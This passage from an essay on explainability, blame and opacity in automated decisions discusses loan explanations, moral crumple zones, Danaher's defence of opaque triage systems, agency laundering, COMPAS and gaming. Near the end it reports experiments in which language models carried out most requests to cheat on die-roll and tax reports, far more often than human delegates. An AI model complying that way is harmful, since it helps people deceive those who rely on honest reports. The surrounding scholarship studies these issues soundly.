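Another reply is to keep the opaque model but make the provider state how far each explanation can be trusted. Günther and colleagues propose attaching an "explanation card" that does this in plain language. Their sample card, based on old German credit data, tells a refused applicant to open a savings account and put at least 100 Deutschmarks in it. It adds that:

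- the advice still holds if she saves more than that, provided that she doesn't open a current account
- her housing and other loans make no difference
- a change in her job or in the number of people who depend on her might lead to another refusal
- similar applicants younger than 26.5 would get the same advice

A card would have helped the man who owed 30 thousand. It could have shown that the figure of 12 points per thousand holds only for small changes, and that he needs to owe no more than about 12.2 thousand, assuming his income stays the same. The provider has to work out these limits, so the applicant doesn't have to guess them. If the model is so erratic that the advice holds only within a tiny range, an accurate card will include that fact, and the applicant will know not to spend two years following the advice.

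The sample card describes a decision tree, which a person could have read without the card. Finding reliable limits for a much more complex model is harder. Cards also do little to stop a provider from choosing what to explain. A lender that discriminates by ethnicity could issue an accurate card that mentions only savings. Someone independent would have to test the model itself to rule that out.

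## Does explaining a decision put blame on the wrong people?

Babic and Cohen's kidney patient wrongly accused the system of sexism because the explanation she received was misleading. An accurate explanation might also lead people to blame the wrong party. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations may shift blame from a system's developers to the system itself and the people it makes decisions about. Supporters of explainable systems, by contrast, usually expect explanations to make it easier to trace a decision to whoever was responsible.

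### How an explanation could move blame

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To blame someone is to respond to the reasons they acted on.
2. A system that gives reasons looks like an agent that acted on them, so people may blame the system and overlook its developers.
3. Advice on how to get a better result suggests that the decision subject controls the result, so people may blame her if she doesn't get it.
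4. Developers choose what the explanations contain, so they can exploit both effects.

The first step comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that we blame people when their reasons show an attitude that falls short of what we expect from them, and that we change how we relate to them as a result. Most of us would forgive a friend who missed our wedding because she was ill, but not one who stayed at home to watch television. An applicant who reads that her debt is too high for her income may likewise react as if the system had judged her. People also blame agents more if they seem to have acted intentionally or to have been able to prevent the harm. Lima and colleagues expect explanations to make a system look both deliberate and competent, and so to lead people to blame it, though they do not claim that machines deserve blame.

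The step about decision subjects relies on meaningful human control, which requires, among other things, that somebody understands what a system can do and how it affects people. A counterfactual explanation can make the decision subject look like that person. Our loan applicant knows she would have got the loan with 5 thousand less debt. If she applies again next year with the same debt, a loan officer may think the refusal is her own fault. But she didn't choose how heavily the lender penalises debt, and she may have been unable to pay any of it off.

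Knowing a rule sometimes makes people more responsible for what happens to them. A driver who has seen the speed limit has less excuse for breaking it, and if our applicant could easily have paid off the debt, the second refusal is partly her own doing. The argument that explanations put blame on the wrong people is more convincing when the advice is useless or wrong. The man who owed 30 thousand relied on LIME's figure and paid off 12.5 thousand, but his score was still too low. Someone who knew only that he had received advice and failed again might assume he had ignored it.

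Developers could encourage these mistakes. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a suspect act by attributing it to an algorithm. A lender that writes "the system found your debt too high" draws less attention to its own choices than one that writes "we decided to penalise debt". Lima and colleagues also point to American employment law, under which people who suspect discrimination must prove it. An employer that gives every rejected candidate an explanation may make it seem that detecting discrimination is the candidates' job.

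Lima and colleagues still think that responsible use of automated decision-making requires explainable systems. They prefer interpretable models to post-hoc explanations because an interpretable model draws attention to its developers' choices. They suggest explanations could state that the system has no intentions of its own. They also want binding laws that set out in advance what developers, decision-makers and decision subjects are each responsible for, because companies could use voluntary explanations to fend off regulation.

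### Do people blame a system more when it explains itself?

*Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) found that people hold AI systems responsible for what they do. Its representative sample of 1,653 Germans read about doctors making a diagnosis with an AI's help. The argument also depends on the claim that explanations increase this tendency.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested that claim in three experiments with 1,153 Americans. In the first, 209 people read about a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected on behalf of a firm. Some participants saw no explanation, some read that the applicant lacked experience, and some read that the AI had rejected her because she was a woman. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI, its developer and the firm deserved. The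 other two experiments, with 406 and 538 people, concerned a hospital's AI that had classed an emergency patient as non-critical. After a long wait, the patient either received medication or died.

Over the three experiments, ordinary explanations did not change how much people blamed the AI, its developer or the organisation using it. About 380 people received each kind of explanation, so a large effect would probably have been detected. Discriminatory explanations increased blame of the developer most and blame of the organisation somewhat less, but hardly affected blame of the AI. This was also true in the third experiment, where some explanations in a kidney failure case cited race, which doctors have lawfully used in treating kidney disease.

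When an explanation revealed something wrong, people blamed humans for it, as supporters of explainable systems would hope. But a real company is unlikely to tell a candidate that it rejected her for being a woman. It could say instead that she lacked experience, and in these experiments people blamed the developer and the firm no more when given that explanation than when given none. The results count against the second step of the 2022 argument but support the fourth, since developers of a discriminatory system can benefit from making its explanations look respectable.

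In the first experiment of *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024), 410 people judged from photographs whether 15 mushrooms were edible, with the help of an AI app. About half saw only the app's verdicts, while the rest also saw which parts of each picture had mattered most, along with example pictures. Everyone then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and poisoned a friend. Those who had seen explanations blamed the AI less, at 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 7 compared with 4.15 for the others, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they blamed themselves.

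The reduction did not appear in a second experiment, which tested three kinds of visual explanation separately on 501 people. Average blame of the AI was 4.72 without explanations and between 4.53 and 4.62 with them, and none of these differences was significant. Explanations may slightly reduce blame of the system or have no effect, but neither set of experiments gives evidence that they increase it.

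All of these explanations were pictures or single sentences. A chatbot that defends a refusal in the first person and answers follow-up questions looks much more like an agent, so people might still blame it more than a system that gives no explanation.

### Is there only so much blame to go round?

In the second mushroom experiment, people who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more, with a correlation of 0.63. This does not fit another assumption behind the argument, that people who blame the machine will blame its developers less. How much people blamed the AI had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much they blamed themselves, so there was little sign that they were using the app as a scapegoat.

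In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, participants explained in their own words why they had or hadn't blamed the AI. Those who treated the AI as blameworthy gave it about 1.8 points more blame than others, and also gave its developer about 0.3 points more. People who emphasised that humans had programmed the AI did show a trade-off, blaming the AI about 1 point less and its developer 0.5 points more. Reminding people of who built a system might therefore shift some blame to the developer, but the evidence is only a correlation between people's comments and their ratings.

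Unlike ordinary people, courts often have to divide blame into shares that add up to 100%, and the law does not let an AI system bear any of it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the AI's share. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that relied on a voice cloned from the victim's TikTok videos. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, and divided the fault again.

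About a third of the participants had blamed the AI. In 27% to 73% of the cases where they had, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues counted, some of that blame moved to the victim or the AI's user. Even a small shift can cost the victim a lot of money. Suppose someone lost $100,000, and a juror who had found her faultless shifts 5 percentage points of the fault from the AI to her. She would receive $95,000 under one common rule, but nothing under a stricter rule called contributory negligence, which bars compensation for anyone even partly at fault.

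Nguyen and colleagues did not give any jurors an explanation from the AI, so their results do not show that explanations cause this shift. If ordinary explanations don't make people blame the AI more, they probably don't increase the blame that later shifts to the victim either. But the experiment shows that people who blame a machine can end up taking money from the person it harmed.

### Blaming the person who got the advice

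These experiments don't test the 2022 argument's most distinctive claim, that explanations make people blame decision subjects. Lima and colleagues didn't ask how much blame Taylor deserved. Leichtmann and colleagues did ask about the poisoned friend, whose average rating was 3.70 on a scale from 1 (no blame) to 7. This was lower than anyone else's rating but well above 1. One participant thought he should have checked what he was eating. But the friend never used the app or saw an explanation, and the story described him as keen on mushrooms, which may have made him seem more careless.

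There is some reason to expect the effect, because people blame someone for accidental harm partly based on whether they think that person could have prevented it. In the second mushroom experiment, people who thought they could have spotted the app's mistake blamed themselves slightly more (correlation 0.17). A counterfactual explanation shows a refused applicant how to avoid another refusal, so it also gives onlookers a reason to think she could have avoided the first.

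Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could tell all participants about an applicant whom a lender has refused twice, and tell only some of them that after the first refusal the lender advised her to pay off 5,000 of debt. In one version she could have afforded to but didn't, in another she had no spare money, and in a third she paid it off and was refused anyway. If hearing about the advice made participants blame her more only in the first version, their judgement would be reasonable, because she could have followed the advice. The argument holds only if they also blame her more in the other two.

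### The human nearest the machine

Employees who work with an automated system may also take blame that belongs to others. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

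An explanation could make it more likely that staff are blamed for decisions they had little control over. Suppose a transplant coordinator has two minutes to approve each kidney recommendation, and the system displays a paragraph of reasons with each one. If she approves a bad recommendation, the hospital can point out that the faulty reasoning was on her screen. The explanation gave her no more time or authority, but it makes her look more negligent. But staff who must answer for a decision need some way to justify it, and *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* lists this among the arguments for giving doctors explanations. Whether an explanation protects the coordinator or exposes her to blame probably depends on whether she has time to check it and permission to overrule the system.

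The evidence is thin. In the second mushroom experiment, people who had seen example pictures blamed themselves more than people given no explanation (4.95 compared with 4.61), but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. The "user" in *Blaming Humans and Machines* was a firm or hospital rather than an employee. Lima and colleagues cite an early study with the opposite result, in which people blamed a machine's users less when it explained its mistake.

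Employees may also feel less responsible for a decision than others later hold them to be. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people decided whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. They could change their answers after seeing an AI's verdict, which was right only half the time because the researchers had tampered with its data. About half the participants also saw explanations of how the car's features had affected the verdict. Afterwards, people who found the AI more transparent held it more responsible, and those who held it more responsible had more often abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

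The experiment gives only weak evidence that explanations make people feel less responsible and therefore less careful. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent people found the AI, and someone who liked the AI might have rated it highly on everything. Receiving an explanation had a correlation of only 0.10 with attributing responsibility to the AI, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. Participants also never learned whether their answers were right, so they weren't assigning blame for a mistake. In one question, the researchers treated "responsibility" and "contribution" as the same thing.

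### Doctors in front of a jury

A doctor who uses AI could be wrongly blamed in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants acted as jurors and judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. The radiologist's defence was weaker if the AI had found the bleed. If the AI had missed it too, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did so if they had been told how often the AI was wrong when it reported no bleed, perhaps because missing the bleed then seemed an easier mistake to make.

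In Tobia and colleagues' *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), 2,000 American adults judged doctors less liable if they had given standard treatment, and also if they had accepted the AI's advice. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors' views of a radiologist's liability depended on how the AI fitted into the radiologist's work.

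These experiments varied the AI's advice, what jurors knew about its errors and how the doctor used the AI, but not whether the AI gave reasons. An explanation could plausibly help or harm the doctor. A radiologist who overruled an AI that had marked exactly where the bleed was would probably look more careless than one who had seen only the word "abnormal". But if the AI was wrong and gave persuasive reasons, jurors might excuse a doctor for believing it.

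The law may therefore encourage overreliance. *Explainability matters* (2025), a legal analysis, concludes that doctors appear to be safer from liability if they follow the AI's recommendation, and the survey of American adults also suggests this. A doctor who doubts a recommendation has a reason to accept it anyway, and she might be able to cite a written explanation in her defence. Doctors may not always understand these incentives, though. The ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) failed to recognise some of the legal risks of using AI.

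### Fixing responsibility in advance

Even if explanations affect whom people blame, courts could still hold developers liable. Lima and colleagues considered this reply in 2022. They worried that the law would then seem alien to the people it governs, and that the mismatch between law and public opinion could discourage the use of beneficial systems.

The later experiments make this worry less serious. Lima and colleagues also asked participants who was responsible for making sure the decision about Taylor was correct. On the same 0-to-6 scale, the developer averaged 4.10 and Systemy 4.03, compared with 2.66 for the AI. A law that put this duty on companies would match what most people seem to expect.

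*Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* distinguishes everyday blame from the rules organisations use to decide who must answer for what, and argues that these rules can have moral benefits that everyday blame can't. A hospital could decide before it installs a system that a particular executive will answer for its errors, so that blame doesn't fall on the transplant coordinator by default. As Nguyen and colleagues note, a Colorado law of 2026 divides responsibility for certain discriminatory automated decisions between the developers and the organisations that deploy the systems, according to how much each was at fault.

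Under a law like this, a lender gains less by making applicants seem to be in control, but it can still gain by hiding discrimination behind a respectable explanation. Such rules also presuppose that someone should bear the blame. Some philosophers doubt this when every choice would wrong somebody.

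## Can opacity make tragic choices easier to bear?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are worth keeping, because some decisions are so painful that it would be better if no human had to answer for them. Most other writers on these gaps want to close them or deny that they exist. Danaher adds that the machines making such decisions should sometimes be opaque, even though these are among the decisions people most want explained.

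### Choices that fail somebody either way

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors faced a possible shortage of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who both need it, one aged 50 and the other 80. She has a duty to save each of them but can save only one.

Some philosophers deny that this is a real dilemma. They may say that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both patients. Or they may say that a calculation settles the matter, perhaps one using quality-adjusted life years, a measure of benefit common in health economics that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. On this view, if treating the younger patient would produce more of these years, the doctor should treat him and owes the older patient nothing further.

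Danaher replies with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. Someone who thinks he married on a Friday drops that belief when he learns that the date was a Saturday. But someone who chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York may still wish he had seen New York. Similarly, the doctor can make the best choice open to her and still have failed the patient who died. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder, and Danaher calls a choice tragic if every option leaves one.

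Following the philosopher Lisa Tessman, he gives two reasons to expect remainders. Values such as freedom, equality and health don't seem to be measurable on a single scale, so a gain in one does not cancel a loss in another. People are also not interchangeable, so the doctor can't fulfil her duty to one patient by saving the other.

Both reasons are controversial, and Danaher has a fallback for readers who reject them. He says it may be enough that such conflicts seem impossible to resolve, or that people are unsure how to resolve them, because the uncertainty is itself a burden. But this fallback weakens the case for opacity. If the doctor has done nothing wrong and only feels that she has, a clear explanation of why her choice was right might comfort her more than a machine that gives no reasons.

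### Denying, delegating or taking responsibility

Danaher thinks people cope with tragic choices in three ways, each with a drawback. The doctor could, for example, convince herself that there was nothing to regret. She would sleep better and act faster in an emergency, but she would be deceiving herself, and she might stop believing it after meeting enough bereaved families.

She could instead take responsibility for the choice and live with it. This is honest and may make her a better moral agent, but others may punish her for a decision that had no right answer. As in Elish's moral crumple zone, they may also blame her for things she did not control.

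Someone facing a tragic choice could also delegate it. When two farmers can't agree on a fair way to divide a field, they can ask an arbitrator, who spares them the argument. To be useful, the arbitrator has to choose a specific division, not just tell them to divide it fairly. But delegation shifts the burden to somebody else. Danaher's example is the content moderators who look at traumatic posts so that Facebook's users don't have to. People who always delegate may also lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

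A machine could take over the choice without suffering from it, but Danaher argues that this helps only if people accept the resulting responsibility gap. If the family or a court holds the doctor who followed the system responsible for each death, she is no better off. He wants people to accept before the decision that no human has a duty to make it or bear its moral burden, which would make it senseless to blame someone afterwards.

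He limits the argument to tragic choices and to machines that do not suffer. He would also delegate only to a reliable system that accounts for the moral trade-offs, and not so often that people stop exercising their own judgement.

### Why the machine might have to be opaque

Handing the choice to a machine does not remove the burden if someone has to write down the trade-off first. Suppose that with the ventilator the 80-year-old has a 70% chance of surviving and would then live another 8 years, while the 50-year-old has a 50% chance and would live another 30. A hospital might rank them like this, where *w* is the weight it gives to each further year of life:

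Priority = chance of survival (%) + *w* × further years

The older patient scores 70 + 8*w* and the younger scores 50 + 30*w*, so they tie when *w* is about 0.91. The older patient wins by 76.4 to 74 if the hospital sets *w* at 0.8, but the younger wins by 80 to 78 if it sets *w* at 1. Whoever chooses *w* will know that a slightly different value would have favoured the other patient, and so will the families if the hospital publishes the formula.

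The hospital could instead train a model on thousands of past triage decisions and have it produce only a ranking. Nobody would then write down a value for *w*. Danaher has this kind of system in mind when he says we can design machines that, much like human judgement, combine many considerations without making clear how much each one counts. He regards this opacity as an advantage in tragic cases.

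But the trade-off is still there, and anyone who can run the model can find it by entering pairs of imaginary patients, varying their ages and chances of survival, and seeing where the ranking flips. The weight given to a year of life also comes from past doctors' decisions, including any prejudices behind them. Danaher's own conditions are hard to meet with a system like this. To be confident that it takes proper account of the trade-offs, someone has to test how it ranks patients, and that person will then know roughly how much a year of life counts.

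### An older defence of not looking

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argued that societies ration lifesaving goods in ways that obscure the conflict between their values. A society may hold that life is beyond price and still decide how many dialysis machines to buy. They distinguished deciding how much of a good to provide from deciding who gets it. By the time doctors are choosing between patients, the shortage can look like bad luck, even if a budget caused it. Calabresi and Bobbitt were also interested in bodies such as the jury, which gives no reasons for its verdicts and so never has to state a general rule about whose claim counts for more. Danaher's opaque machine would work similarly.

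Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) quotes a puzzle that Calabresi put to his students. An evil deity offers society any gift that doesn't save lives. In return, the deity will pick a thousand young people at random each year and kill them horribly. Almost all the students refuse. Calabresi then asks how this gift differs from the car, which was killing about 55,000 people a year. Most people would reject that many deaths as an explicit bargain, but they live with them when nobody has to propose the bargain or pick the victims.

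The students' reaction helps to explain why societies avoid stating these trade-offs, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Avoidance may not work for long, either. According to Kirkus Reviews, *Tragic Choices* finds fault with markets, political bodies, lotteries and custom, and concludes that societies tend to move in cycles. People see that an accepted method violates some of their values, reform it, and later challenge the reform. An opaque triage system would probably go through the same cycle once a journalist or a grieving family worked out whom it tended to pass over.

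### Would a lottery do?

One objection is that the doctor could be spared the tragic choice by tossing a coin, which involves no opacity. Danaher takes this objection from the legal scholars Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky, who defended lotteries for some evenly balanced disputes. For example, when three sailors are on a raft that can carry only two, they can draw lots. A lottery is quick and completely transparent, favours nobody, and makes no judgement about whose life is worth more.

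Danaher accepts lotteries in some cases but points out that many tragic choices are not evenly balanced. If one patient has a 70% chance of surviving with the ventilator and another has 10%, and both will die without it, always giving it to the first saves 0.7 lives on average, while tossing a coin saves 0.4. Triage guidelines generally reject a pure lottery and favour the patients most likely to survive. Danaher also mentions decisions about funding hospitals or medical technologies, where a machine could weigh more considerations than a person could keep in mind.

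This is a good reason to want a system that weighs evidence, but the system doesn't have to be opaque. A hospital could rank patients by their chance of survival and draw lots when two patients' chances are within, say, five percentage points. Everyone could know the rule, and nobody would have to choose between patients whose chances were nearly equal.

### Who answers for handing over the choice?

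The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision to a machine are as responsible for the result as if they had made the decision themselves. This would apply to managers who have a machine divide a hospital's budget. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) illustrates his view with a hospital that uses software to run a weighted lottery for scarce resources. On his view, the staff are as responsible for the outcome as if they had thrown darts at a weighted dartboard.

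Danaher agrees that the managers are responsible for deciding to delegate. But he says this decision can be blameless even when making the choice themselves would not have been, just as the farmers can be right to go to an arbitrator whatever the arbitrator decides. He adds that recognizing how tragic such choices are should make us slower to blame anyone. And if nobody ought to be held responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, delegating it does not let anyone escape responsibility they should bear.

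The comparison with an arbitrator is weaker than it looks, because the farmers can ask the arbitrator to defend the decision. An opaque machine cannot defend its decision, and under Danaher's proposal no human has to either. His other replies are convincing about blame, but responsibility involves more than blame. Rubel, Castro and Pham hold in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that being morally responsible for something means owing other people an account of one's reasons. A hospital can owe a family that account even if nobody at the hospital deserves blame.

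Lang and colleagues separate the two in a similar way. They imagine a radiologist who suspects a tumour is malignant but defers to an opaque system that is usually more accurate than he is. The system is wrong and the patient dies. They think the radiologist doesn't deserve all the blame, and that there is a real responsibility gap. But they want the people involved to voluntarily take and share responsibility. The hospital would explain recommendations to patients and answer for past harm, while the developers would try to anticipate errors and stop them from happening again. On those terms, they would permit opaque medical systems.

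The developers may find it hard to do their part. Lang and colleagues describe a New York hospital that in 2012 wrongly discharged a 12-year-old boy, who soon died of sepsis. The hospital introduced new checks before discharge, partly to protect later patients and partly, Lang and colleagues argue, because it owed this to the boy and his family. With an opaque model, a hospital may never find out what went wrong, so it can't promise a patient's family that it has fixed the fault.

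### Passing a decision off as the machine's

Danaher's argument could also give powerful people an excuse. Rubel and colleagues describe a head of department who wants to abolish a subject without angering those who teach it. She sets up a committee of people who she knows will abolish it, and then says that the committee decided. They call this agency laundering, and define it by five conditions:

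1. Someone is morally responsible for a certain matter.
2. They give another person, process or machine a causal role in it.
3. They imply that this other party is neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the role.
4. In doing so, they obscure how much they themselves caused.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what happened.

One of their cases is Facebook, whose automated system let advertisers target people with anti-Semitic interests. According to Danaher, the company promised changes but cited its system's complexity and denied responsibility for what had already happened.

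Danaher replies that if nobody ought to be held responsible for a tragic choice, then delegating it to a system doesn't let anyone escape responsibility they should bear. He accepts that people may call a choice tragic when it is not, so he wants them to settle openly whether it is tragic before anyone delegates it. If the system does unexpected harm, an insurance fund could compensate the victims without anyone being found at fault.

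His demand for openness at that stage is sensible, and some triage policies show what it could involve. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) allows rationing only if critical care is overwhelmed, or soon will be, after the hospital has done everything it can to expand capacity and serious efforts to transfer patients elsewhere in the region have failed. A hospital that skipped those steps could not claim it had no alternative.

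But openness beforehand isn't enough, because a system built for tragic choices will also make some that are not tragic. Suppose the model has learned from past decisions to rank uninsured patients lower. Passing over a patient for that reason is ordinary discrimination, and somebody should answer for it. But from outside, it may look the same as a tragic choice between two patients with equal claims. People need to be able to examine how the system ranks patients to tell which deaths belong in the responsibility gap.

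### The dispute over COMPAS

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2018 that algorithms are useful because they make trade-offs explicit.

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the risk tool used by American courts, wrongly rated black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant much the same risk whatever the defendant's race. An invented example shows how both could be right:

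| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk and rearrested | 30 | 12 |
| Labelled high risk but not rearrested | 20 | 8 |

In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high risk are rearrested, and the tool catches 60% of the people who are rearrested. But among those who are not rearrested, it wrongly labels 20 out of 50 in group A (40%) and only 8 out of 80 in group B (10%). When rearrest rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool that catches anyone can make all three percentages equal across the groups, so someone has to decide which kind of equality to give up.

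A judge who relies on instinct faces the same conflict, but nobody sees how she resolves it. Danaher calls the result a good illustration of tragic choice. He concedes that explicit systems make such choices harder to ignore, and that this can be a benefit. But he denies that this is always a benefit, since we could build systems that leave the trade-off vague.

The history of COMPAS is evidence against the vague option. Its formula was secret, but journalists still found the disparity by comparing its scores with what later happened to the defendants, and the secrecy gave people another reason to distrust the system. The argument that followed was also useful, because a legislature that understands the conflict can decide how to resolve it. If the system is vague, that decision stays with the developer or with nobody in particular.

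### Are responsibility gaps good even without tragedy?

In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that we have some reason to welcome responsibility gaps even when the right decision is clear. Suppose a government must choose whether officials or an automated system will decide who receives financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, including denying some people money they are owed. If officials decide, some of them also become responsible for wronging those people. Mainz and colleagues think this is bad for the officials, even if nobody blames them.

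To support that claim, they imagine a parent whose daughter is in hospital after a fight with another girl. One girl attacked and the other defended herself, but nobody will ever find out who the attacker was. The parent should still hope that it was not her daughter. Similarly, two racist recruiters who reject black applicants without guilt would have better lives if a machine took over their work. Danaher's argument doesn't cover the recruiters, who have no dilemma and feel no distress.

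One might object that automation also takes away the good of deciding rightly. Mainz and colleagues reply that the bad of deciding wrongly outweighs this good. Suppose each correct decision is worth +10 and each wrong one −10. Someone who makes two correct decisions then scores the same as someone who makes three and rejects a fourth applicant out of prejudice, but almost anyone would rather be the first person.

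They claim only that there is some reason to want a gap, and that other reasons may outweigh it. That reason seems weak compared with the interests of the people who were denied aid. It also doesn't favour opacity as such. The officials are better off because they no longer make the decisions, and they would be just as well off if the system applied a short published rule. The few people who wrote the rule, rather than the many officials, would then be responsible for its mistakes.

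The same is true of the content moderators, whom the law professor Rebecca Crootof discusses in a largely admiring review of Danaher's paper for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship. She writes that if software could sort traumatic posts as well as people do, using it would spare the moderators harm. They would no longer have to look at the posts, whether or not the software could explain its decisions. Crootof still expects to keep arguing for closing accountability gaps.

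Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, goes further than Danaher on blame. She argues that our practices of blaming people are badly flawed, so the responsibility gaps that machines create are neither new nor a threat to anything we ought to value. But she thinks the people behind AI systems, and their agendas, matter more than how opaque the systems are. Someone who agrees with her about blame could still want to know what those people designed a system to do.

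### What people ask machines to do for them

If delegation distances people from a painful choice, it may also distance them from a dishonest one. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In the first, 597 Americans each saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine, in one of three ways, to report for them. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar.

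| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the machine misreport a die roll without explicitly telling it to, whereas writing a rule would require them to state that it should report a six when the die shows a two.

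The 15% may exaggerate the effect. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the one for maximum accuracy as honest, so about 14% of people would have seemed honest if everyone had chosen at random. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half cheated as much as possible, well above the 14% that random choice would produce.

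Vagueness seems to have mattered more than the use of a machine. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model to report the die rolls, they did not ask the machine to cheat significantly more often than the human. In a similar experiment on tax, they asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%. But the machines complied much more often. Across the two tasks, they carried out about 60% to 95% of the requests to cheat fully, compared with about 25% to 40% for humans. A human delegate may refuse an unethical request, and a hospital that replaces its triage committee with a machine loses that protection.

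Other experiments are more reassuring. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that when people could secretly let a language model decide for them, they often did, but this did not lower payoffs. However, that study tested secrecy about whether a machine had decided, not about how it decided. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) presents evidence that delegating to machines can make people more cooperative. It also cites an experiment in which people who had to pick a human to share out money for them tended to pick whoever would give away least, so people can also gain moral distance by delegating to other humans.

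Cheating at dice differs from a tragic choice because there is an honest answer and everyone knows it. The experiments therefore don't show that doctors would misuse an opaque triage system. They are more relevant to the people who commission one, since a hospital also has selfish options, such as favouring patients who are cheaper to treat. A hospital that has to write down its rule must state that preference, but one that can ask for a system that makes good use of resources may get the same result without stating it. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding systems that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

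These experiments also don't test Danaher's central assumption that people feel less distress when a machine makes the choice. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but could not clearly interpret the answers. A doctor who watches a patient die because of a ranking she doesn't understand might feel worse than one who applied a rule she believed in.

### Relief for the doctor

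Danaher makes a good case that a bedside doctor who didn't cause a shortage shouldn't have to choose between her own patients or spend years defending the choice. But a hospital can spare her this without an opaque system. It can give the decision to a separate triage team, publish the criteria in advance and protect staff who follow them in good faith. Software could also apply the criteria, and since it feels no distress, they wouldn't need to be hidden for its sake. The doctor could then tell the family what the criteria were and that she could not change them.

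Opacity would give extra relief mainly to the people who would otherwise have to set *w*. Their task is unpleasant, but they do it before they know which patients their choice will affect, and they can share it with colleagues and consult the public. They also have the most to gain from agency laundering, so they are the last people who should be excused from giving reasons.

The families also bear a burden, which Danaher hardly discusses. Some would rather not learn that their father would have had the ventilator if the rule had given slightly less weight to each year of life. Others would suspect, if given no reason, that the decision was based on money or race. A hospital that knows its own rule can explain it to the families who ask and leave the others alone, but a hospital with an opaque system can't explain the decision even to those who ask.

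Calabresi and Bobbitt's concern is harder to answer. A hospital that publishes *w* tells the public how much less an old person's claim counts than a young person's. This may hurt people who will never need a ventilator, even if nobody found the choice difficult to make.

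## What harm can follow from revealing how decisions are made?

Revealing how decisions are made can help people game them. Loan applicants can change much of what a lender measures, so if they know the rule, some will look for the easiest way to satisfy it, whether or not that makes them better borrowers. A hospital that publishes how it weighs a year of life may upset older people, but they can't use this information to cheat, because they can't change their age. Explanations can also expose private facts about people or give outsiders enough information to copy a model.

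### Gaming and honest improvement

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) distinguishes gaming, which gets people decisions they don't merit, from other ways of using a known rule. A woman who learns how an employer's software reads CVs could game it by lying about her experience. She could also take a course in a program that the job requires, which would make her a better candidate. If the software wrongly marks women down, she could remove the signs of her sex from her CV, which would correct the mistake. All three would improve her chances, but only lying would make the employer's decision worse.

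An invented example illustrates the damage gaming can do. A lender has 100 applicants, one at each score from 0 to 99, and those who score 50 or more are good borrowers. Anyone can add up to 10 points through worthless effort, such as opening credit cards they don't need.

If the lender publishes a pass mark of 50, the ten people who score 40 to 49 fake higher scores and are accepted. The lender responds by raising the mark to 60, which they can't reach even by faking. But the ten good borrowers who score 50 to 59 now have to fake too. If they all do, the lender accepts exactly the right fifty people and its accuracy figures look perfect, although ten good borrowers have wasted time and money. Any who are too honest to fake, or don't realise they need to, are rejected.

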